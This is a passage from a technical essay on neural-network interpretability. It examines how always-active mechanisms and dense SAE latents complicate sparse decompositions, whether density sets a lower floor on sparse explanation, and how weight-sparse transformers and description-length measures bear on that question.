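Bushnaq and colleagues justify their focus on rare use by arguing that nobody could decompose a network that uses all its mechanisms on every input. The network that turns (a, b) into (3a, 2b) is a counterexample, as is the earlier sum 3a + 2b. The mixing calculation shows that many sets of parts fit the network equally well and that we can't choose among them by frequency of use. It doesn't suggest that the network has no parts. The argument therefore fairly describes what their losses can detect, but it doesn't hold for networks in general.

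Their wording allows a weaker condition, that a network does not use all its mechanisms to the same degree. Two always-active mechanisms could meet this condition by varying in strength. The current method makes little use of such variation because it usually treats pieces as either necessary or unnecessary. The researchers suggest using a graded scale instead, on which weaker contributions would drop out first as the description gets shorter.

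A reader raised the same issue in an online discussion of the paper, suggesting that the approach depends on each piece affecting only a small subset of tokens. One of the researchers cited the previous-token pair as evidence against this, but granted that the method would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were in use on every token. The researcher expected this to be much easier if the circuits were idle some of the time, unless they were always idle together. The table above is consistent with both parts of this reply, although it suggests that separating circuits that are idle on only 1% of tokens would still be difficult in practice.

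Agreement between runs is weak. The average similarity is 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, well above the 0.13 for untrained pieces but far from 1. These averages are weak evidence of mixing among the always-active pieces, because they cover thousands of pieces, most of which are rarely active. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect a more general cause, that a network may have a range of equally good decompositions.

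### Choosing inputs on which one mechanism is idle

The most direct remedy is to find text on which only one of the two mechanisms is active. The choice of text matters, as Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) show in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. They decompose only the mechanisms that a model uses on some target text, and let one large catch-all piece per matrix handle everything else. When they trained the decomposition on the target text alone, its pieces reproduced the target outputs correctly, but removing any of them disrupted the model on other text. This happened because the target text's activation vectors cover only some directions, so nothing determines how the pieces behave in the others. Training on general text as well largely fixed the problem.

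In one test, the target was just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the four-layer model completes with "np" and "pd". The researchers also decomposed the model for each prompt separately. Of the 77 pieces in the joint decomposition, 18 had a strong match only for the first prompt, 19 only for the second, and 32 for both. The other 8 had no strong match. The 32 shared pieces are always active on the target, so separating them requires other text. Two runs from different starting points agreed well, especially on read directions.

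Some quantities, such as token position, are present in all natural text, so a researcher cannot remove them by choosing different text. The researcher could instead hold the corresponding direction constant inside the model, but the later layers would then receive activation vectors unlike any in training, and their responses might reveal little about how they normally work.

Redundancy can also hide an always-active mechanism. If two mechanisms do the same job and either alone is enough, a decomposition could mark one as necessary and the other as unnecessary on every token. Vigouroux and Sharkey warn that their method might lose such a mechanism in the catch-all piece, and consider the problem unsolved for full decompositions too.

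### Using statistical independence

If both quantities vary on every token but independently of each other, an analyst may be able to recover them from their distributions. Independent component analysis (ICA) takes mixed signals and looks for directions along which the values are as independent as possible. Many versions search for the directions whose values are least Gaussian, because a sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves. An analyst could apply ICA to the numbers that two always-active pieces read and use the result to choose A.

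Excess kurtosis is a common measure of how far a distribution is from a bell curve. It is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −1.2 for one spread evenly over a range. Suppose a and b are independent and both spread evenly between −1 and 1. The excess kurtosis is −1.2 along the original axes and −0.6 along axes rotated by 45 degrees. ICA finds the original axes because the excess kurtosis is furthest from zero along them. If a and b are instead Gaussian with equal variance, the excess kurtosis is 0 at every angle, so ICA can't resolve the ambiguity described earlier.

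In the evenly spread example, preferring rarely used pieces would give the wrong answer. Suppose the weights pass a and b on unchanged, and a piece counts as unnecessary when it would write less than 0.1. Each original piece is necessary on 90% of tokens, but each rotated piece is necessary on only about 86%, because the sum of two such variables is near zero more often than either alone. An analyst who minimised the number of necessary pieces would choose the rotated pair.

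ICA also has a weakness, because two separate mechanisms may read quantities that aren't independent. For example, language models usually predict better with more preceding text, so position and confidence are likely to be correlated. ICA would then tend to return combinations of the two that are closer to independent, which might not be what either mechanism reads.

### Intervening on one quantity at a time

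An analyst can't decide between the two pairs by experimenting on the matrix alone. The additivity test gives zero for a linear map along any two directions, so the original and mixed pieces both pass. Removing a mixed piece also changes the output in a repeatable way, which the analyst could easily mistake for proof that the piece is a natural unit.

Editing the input text can help. If an edit changes a but not b, the reading of the piece for b should stay the same. In the mixed pair, both readings change, because they are (a + b)/2 and (a − b)/2. However, the analyst must already suspect what a and b are and find an edit that affects only one of them.

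Another demanding test is to exchange the pieces' write directions. In the (3a, 2b) example, doing this with the original pieces gives (3b, 2a), so each input now controls the other's output. Doing it with the mixed pieces gives (3a, −2b), which only reverses a sign. Vigouroux and Sharkey exchanged write directions in a 12-layer model, using two pairs of pieces specific to the "numpy" and "pandas" prompts. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions hardly changed on most other text. Training had not optimised the pieces for this exchange, so the result is better evidence than a successful removal. But these pieces are rarely active, and nobody appears to have tried the same test on two always-active pieces in one matrix.

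### Comparing what the pieces affect

Two always-active pieces may also differ in what later parts of the network do with their outputs. Frequency cannot show this, and grouping methods based on it can go badly wrong. Bushnaq and colleagues combine related pieces into larger components by description length. For two pieces that are necessary equally often, their rule is to merge if

α < [c/(1 − c)] × ½·log₂k

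Here c is the share of one piece's tokens on which the other is also necessary, k is the number of groups, and α sets how heavily large groups are penalized. With 9,972 groups, two unrelated pieces that are each necessary on 5% of tokens merge only if α is below 0.35, but two that are each necessary on 96.7% of tokens merge at any α up to about 195. The rule would rightly combine the previous-token query and key pieces, but it would also combine almost any other always-active pair.

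Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms* compares grouping by joint activity with grouping by effect on the output. Each method was scored on how well it recovered the correct groups, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 20 decompositions of small networks with known mechanisms, joint activity scored 0.99 and the main measure of output effects scored −0.01. On 27 artificial decompositions in which joint activity carried no usable signal, joint activity scored about 0 and output effects scored 0.36.

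In the artificial cases, as with always-active pieces, everything is active together, so joint activity is uninformative. Mayner cautions that the result doesn't mean output effects work whenever joint activity fails. Output effects did badly, for example, when mechanisms with independent triggers had similar effects. In the 67-million-parameter language model, groups based on joint activity again did better than the alternatives, which is unsurprising when most of its pieces are rarely active. All of these tests also start from pieces the decomposition has already found, so they can't show whether output effects would separate mechanisms mixed within a single piece.

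Another option is to prefer pieces with few connections. In the (3a, 2b) example, each original piece has one non-zero weight and each mixed piece has four, even when both inputs are always active. Counting connections would therefore select the original pair where counting active pieces could not. In an ordinary transformer, though, the individual entries of the residual stream have no special meaning, so a simple mechanism may have non-zero weights almost everywhere. One way around this, described in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, is to train a model with most of its weights fixed at zero. This guarantees sparse interactions, but such models take a great deal of compute to train.

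## Does density set a lower limit on sparse explanation?

If some of a network's variables take a new value on every token, an accurate account of the network has to include them on every token. This suggests that every accurate description has some minimum number of active parts, whatever directions, level of detail or method it uses. To show that this minimum exists and is large, researchers would need an argument about all possible descriptions, and each measured density comes from only one description.

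### Defining the floor

Fix a set of allowed descriptions, such as all dictionaries of at most n latents, and a measure of error, such as the share of the activation vectors' variance that a description misses. The floor on sparse explanation is the lowest L0 that any allowed description D reaches with an error of at most ε:

F(ε) = min L0(D), over all allowed D with error(D) ≤ ε

The definition adapts rate-distortion theory, Shannon's study of the shortest message that conveys a signal within a given error. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) applies the theory to SAEs by replacing message length with the number of active latents, while *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the latents' total activity. The 2026 paper treats the dictionary as shared and so doesn't count its size. Without a limit on n, however, a lookup table with one latent per activation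 vector would reduce the lower limit to one active latent at any accuracy.

A measured L0 is only an upper bound on the floor, and it can be a loose one. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares SAE designs on Pythia-160M, a small open model, at an L0 of about 32. The standard ReLU design missed 16% of the variance, TopK missed 10%, and a design called MP-SAE, which picks its latents one after another, missed only 4%. Someone who had tried only the first two might have concluded that an error of 4% takes far more than 32 active latents. (MP-SAE's accuracy had a price, since 28% of its dictionary was unusable, mostly because of duplicates.)

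For a lower bound, we can count bits. Suppose k independent quantities vary on every token, with bell-shaped distributions and equal variance. Conveying one of them with an error of 1% of its variance takes at least ½·log₂100 = 3.3 bits on average. An active latent can convey at most log₂n bits by which latent it is, plus B bits by its strength. So, roughly,

L0 ≥ (k/2)·log₂(1/ε) / (B + log₂n)

Deng and colleagues fitted much of the dense signal in one layer of Gemma 2 2B into 24 dimensions. If those dimensions held 24 quantities of this kind, encoding their values would take about 80 bits per token. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, with 7 bits for each strength, an active latent conveys at most 24 bits, so the dictionary would need at least 3.3 active latents per token.

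| Description of the 24 quantities, at an error of 1% | Latents in total | Active per token |
|---|---|---|
| A pair of opposite latents for each quantity | 48 | 24 |
| Random directions, picked one after another | 131,072 | about 6 |
| Lower bound for any dictionary of this size | 131,072 | 3.3 |

The middle row is an estimate for a dictionary of random directions, whose latents have no meaning. There are so many directions in 24 dimensions that one of them always lies fairly close to the vector, and picking it removes more than half of the remaining error. After about six picks, the error is below 1%. Each latent is active on about one token in 22,000, so the dictionary contains no dense latents, although all 24 quantities vary on every token. High density in the model's variables therefore sets only a weak limit on the number of active parts, unless each part must also correspond to one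 variable.

### Small constant floors and growing ones

If the rules do require this, k always-active variables add k parts to every explanation. If k is 20 and another 80 parts are active on a typical token, L0 is 100, but the same 20 parts appear every time, so an analyst has to learn them only once. Similarly, weather reports always give the temperature and the wind, and this doesn't make them hard to follow.

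A floor that grows with the model would be much more serious. If a tenth of the residual stream's dimensions carried always-active variables, GPT-2 small, with 768 dimensions, would have about 77, and a model with 16,384 dimensions would have about 1,638. The floor could also grow with the accuracy required of the explanation. Twenty parts might explain most of a model's behaviour, while explaining the last few percent might take thousands. Evidence that k is above zero doesn't distinguish between these cases.

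### From dense latents to a floor

The case for a serious floor usually starts from the persistence of dense latents. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Dense latents remain when researchers retrain an SAE, train it for longer or enlarge its dictionary.
2. They therefore reflect the model's activations, not a fault of training.
3. The model's own variables are therefore dense.
4. Every accurate description therefore has many active parts on every input.
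5. The model therefore has no sparse explanation.

The evidence for the first step is good but narrow. Sun and colleagues compared only two dictionary sizes, although dense features also persisted in Anthropic's much larger dictionary. Whether dense features persist also depends on the loss, because a penalty on frequent latents can remove them. The retraining experiment supports the second step.

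The third step doesn't follow from the second, because a crowded bundle of sparse variables could also produce a dense signal. The fourth step fails even if the third is true, because it generalizes from the SAEs people have trained to every description anyone could write. The dictionary of random directions is a counterexample.

Restricting the fourth step to descriptions with one part per variable would repair it, but the fifth would still fail, because "many" need not mean "too many". Rajamanoharan and colleagues found at most about 78 dense latents in a dictionary of 131,000. If all of them were indispensable and active on 30% of tokens, they would add about 23 to L0. Descriptions would be noticeably longer, but an analyst could still learn 78 recurring quantities.

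### What larger dictionaries leave unexplained

Evidence from error scaling comes closer to covering all descriptions, or at least all SAEs. If error levels off above zero as dictionaries grow, with L0 fixed, then no SAE of that kind can do better without more active latents. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* fitted a formula to SAEs trained on GPT-4 in which the error has two terms. One shrinks as the dictionary grows. The other depends only on K, the number of active latents:

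irreducible error = 0.267 × K^(−0.085)

For a dictionary of 16 million latents with K = 32, this second term makes up two thirds of the predicted error. Doubling K reduces the term by only 6%, and halving the term would take about 3,500 times as many active latents. The formula can't hold at that scale, because reconstruction becomes trivial once K approaches the number of entries in the activation vector. Within the range where it does hold, the minimum number of active latents rises steeply with the accuracy required.

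The same study found that larger language models need SAEs with more total latents to reach the same error when K, the number of latents active per token, is fixed. This result therefore doesn't show that the lower limit on active latents rises with model size.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the activation vector, and called the part it could not predict nonlinear error. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, nonlinear error stayed roughly constant across more than a tenfold range of dictionary sizes when L0 was fixed, but fell when L0 rose. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. SAEs trained on the nonlinear error alone reconstructed it poorly and had less interpretable latents, so the nonlinear error probably contains relatively few ordinary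 features that a bigger dictionary would capture.

Chris Olah used the same phrase, "dark matter", for almost the opposite idea in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. A dictionary with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops there. Olah estimated that there are at least a hundred times more features, nearly all extremely rare. If so, an explanation of any one token could still be short, and the difficulty would be the total number of features.

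Rare features could also produce a curve that looks almost flat. In the model of *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, the error falls as N^(−α) for a dictionary of N latents, where α depends on how quickly features become rarer. If α is 0.1, making the dictionary 64 times as large removes only a third of the error. Olah's account less easily explains why SAEs trained on the nonlinear error perform poorly.

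Another possible explanation is the geometry of the activations. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling curves to 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of the two Gemma models. Error fell with dictionary size at different rates in different layers, and the shape of the activations predicted these rates better than depth alone did. In a separate experiment on 150 artificial surfaces, the number of dimensions governed how fast error fell, and curvature governed how much error remained in the largest SAEs.

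By a rough calculation, an SAE that covers a surface with patches half as wide needs 4 times as many patches in two dimensions and about a million times as many in 20. Twenty quantities that vary together on every token could therefore produce an error that seems fixed at any practical dictionary size. But this limit applies to flat parts that approximate a curved surface, and a vocabulary with curved parts might avoid it. The evidence for a true asymptote is also weak, because only six of the 68 layers have SAEs in enough sizes to estimate one.

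MP-SAE is another reason for caution, because at the same L0 it left less than half as much variance unexplained as TopK did. When Engels and colleagues kept an existing dictionary and improved only the choice of latents for each input, the nonlinear error barely fell. The two studies used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some of the apparent floor depends on how an SAE learns its dictionary.

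### Networks trained to have few connections

Researchers can train a network to be sparse from the start instead of searching for a sparse description of an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with models of Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes (neurons, attention channels, and reads and writes of the residual stream) that could still do the task when every other node was fixed at its average value.

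These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One node detects a quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

The networks are less sparse in their activations. Training allowed one activation in four to be nonzero, well above the usual 10% threshold for a dense latent, and Gao and colleagues found that sparse weights let the networks use more active units without the units becoming mixtures. One circuit contains an always-active variable. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and writes the result, a measure of nesting depth, at every token. The researchers predicted from this that very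 long lists would dilute the average and cause mistakes. They confirmed this, and found that long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

This shows that a network can do these tasks with few connections, which puts an upper bound on how many the tasks need, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network does them in the same way. In a preliminary test, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with maps to and from an existing dense one. When they changed the sparse model's record of the quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second test on a different task had a weaker effect.

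With the total number of parameters fixed, models with sparser weights predict text less well, and matching an ordinary model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. Some of this inefficiency comes from neurons that stop working during training and from hardware that handles scattered weights badly, so it can't all be attributed to removing inherently dense computation. Increasing model size also improved both capability and interpretability, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they accept that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

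A circuit can also be misleadingly small. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment on short English sentences and again found smaller circuits in most of the sparse models. Drori then invented a nonsense task in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Although the model had no reason to have learned this rule, the search found a circuit that got more than 95% of cases right with about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary pronoun task.

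Part of the problem was that the count left out an always-active quantity, the divisor in the final normalisation step. Removing most nodes shortens the activation vector, so this step divides by a smaller number and amplifies whatever remains. When Drori held the divisor at its original value, the circuits became much larger at the same error. The search also tended to miss nodes that mattered in the full model and had dense, apparently meaningless activations. Drori suspects that these nodes keep the activation vector within its usual range, much like a constant. A circuit's size is therefore an upper bound on the floor only if the error measure covers everything the explanation is meant to predict.

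### When a single weight matters

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied single weights across all of a model's text, rather than circuits for chosen tasks. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the predictions changed most, and had a language model propose up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. A rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule holds recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%. One rule that passed was that the current token is "import" or "from".

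| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on one new sample | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures cover only nonzero weights in MLP layers. The two models of simple stories have the same architecture, so they provide the fairest comparison. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

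The test is poorly suited to always-active mechanisms. It rejects any rule that holds on more than half of all tokens, because otherwise the rule "always" would pass for every weight. A weight that adds a little to the same neuron at every position in a text would therefore fail, however simple its function. As Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge, the rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.

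The low pass rate in dense models also does not show that they lack simple parts. Rotating a sparse model's residual stream would spread each weight's function across many weights without changing the computation, yet the pass rate would presumably fall sharply. Bushnaq and colleagues found parts of a dense model that are combinations of many individual weights, and this test cannot detect such combinations.

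### Counting bits instead of active parts

The dictionary of random directions had only six active latents, but it was a worse explanation than the one with 24. Description length ranks the two correctly. Simple rounding conveys all 24 values in about 86 bits, since an error of 1% doesn't require 7 bits of precision per value. Stating which six of the 131,072 random latents are active takes 93 bits, before giving their strengths or the dictionary itself.

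Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose choosing SAEs in this way. They define the best SAE as the one with the shortest description among those with an error below ε, which is the same form as the floor with bits in place of parts. For a dictionary of D latents, the length per token is at most about

L0 × (B + log₂D)

An SAE for GPT-2 with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents comes to 1,405 bits with B = 7, and sending all 768 entries of the activation vector at the same precision takes 5,376. With one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, L0 is 1 and the formula gives about 2,006 bits. (The paper prints 13,993, the result of multiplying 7 by 1,999 instead of adding them.)

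The comparison favours the SAE, as the paper notes, because the SAE loses 7% of the variance and the other two codes lose nothing. An ideal dense code with the same loss would need at most about 1,470 bits, by the bell-curve formula used earlier. That is too close to the SAE's 1,405 bits to conclude that the sparse description is shorter.

Description length also changes how much a dense latent costs. An efficient code spends few bits on predictable events, and nobody needs to be told that an always-active latent is active. If a latent has density p, and the code treats latents separately, the average cost of saying whether it is active is

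H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives the cost per activation.

| Density | Bits to say whether it is active | Bits for its strength | Total per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 7 | 9.0 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 7 | 11.7 |
| 1% | 8.1 | 7 | 15.1 |
| 0.01% | 14.7 | 7 | 21.7 |

L0 counts every activation as 1, but an activation of a very rare latent takes three times as many bits as one of an always-active latent. L0 therefore overstates how much always-active variables add to the total number of bits, relative to rare ones.

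Combined latents, such as one for "blue square", can also lower L0 even when they make the description longer. Suppose two yes-or-no features are independent and each present on 30% of tokens. An SAE could represent them with two latents, or with three that stand for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". Using three latents instead of two lowers L0 from 0.60 to 0.51 but raises the description length from 1.76 to 1.92 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that this change always lowers L0 in this situation, but shortens the description only if the two features are strongly correlated. They also trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits. The shortest description was built from pen strokes, whereas the sparsest SAEs had latents that resembled whole digits from the training data.

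A full measure of description length includes the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), a study of vision models, adds the description lengths of the codes, the remaining error and the dictionary, spreading the dictionary's length over all the tokens it is used for. The study uses this total to choose how many dimensions each part should have. A multi-dimensional part can therefore be worth using if it shortens the whole description, even if more numbers are active at once.

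A description's subject matters as much as its length. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that SAEs shorten descriptions of activations, and that their own method shortens descriptions of the weights in use. The goal is a short description of the computation, and they call the length of the weights' description "merely a proxy" for this. On an average token, their small language model needs 205 pieces, which form 20,910 possible pairs. A list of 205 simple pieces could be quite manageable if few pairs interacted, but it would leave out nearly all of the explanation if most did.

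They also defend leaving out idle mechanisms, even though these add slight noise. The resulting description is not completely faithful to the network, but it predicts nearly every case of interest and is far shorter, which they usually consider worth the loss. In terms of the floor, they are choosing ε and which errors count.

### Whether to keep sparsity as the goal

Sun and colleagues conclude that dense structure is real. A natural response is to build methods that represent it separately, as Deng and colleagues did with their linear channel. The bit counts support this, since an always-active quantity takes few bits to describe, and the nesting-depth circuit shows that such a quantity can be easy to understand. But moving a signal into a separate channel does not explain it. Someone still has to work out which quantities the channel carries, and a channel with 768 numbers would capture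 everything in GPT-2 small's activations, leaving nothing for the SAE to describe.

A more radical view is that sparsity is the wrong assumption. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses a simple model in which an activation vector has one stable component and a second signal spread thinly over many dimensions. Suppose the second signal covers 100 dimensions, the two have equal total strength, and a TopK rule keeps the 11 largest entries. The rule then keeps the stable component and the ten largest entries of the second signal, which hold only 44% of that signal's strength. The SAE would recover 72% of the total strength and might look successful, despite losing most of what varies from token to token.

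*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) offers weaker support. It trained models in which only the most strongly active units could contribute, and the models became more interpretable while their weights became less sparse. However, the study measured weight sparsity by the total size of the weights, not by how many were zero. Because the training method also imposed sparse activity, the result is evidence against the need for sparse weights, but not against the need for sparsity in general.

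Critics of sparsity also need another way to choose among directions that reconstruct the activations equally well. Statistical independence, few connections and short description length are candidates, but each can fail where sparsity works.

Leask and colleagues doubt that any set of units is privileged. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) adds to that doubt with evidence that a model's own MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as an SAE's latents. If several descriptions do equally well, there may be no fact about how many dense variables a model has, because the count would depend on the description. There could still be a fact about the minimum, for example that every allowed description needs at least 12 active parts, even if many different descriptions reach that minimum. It would depend only on which descriptions are allowed and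 how much error is acceptable.
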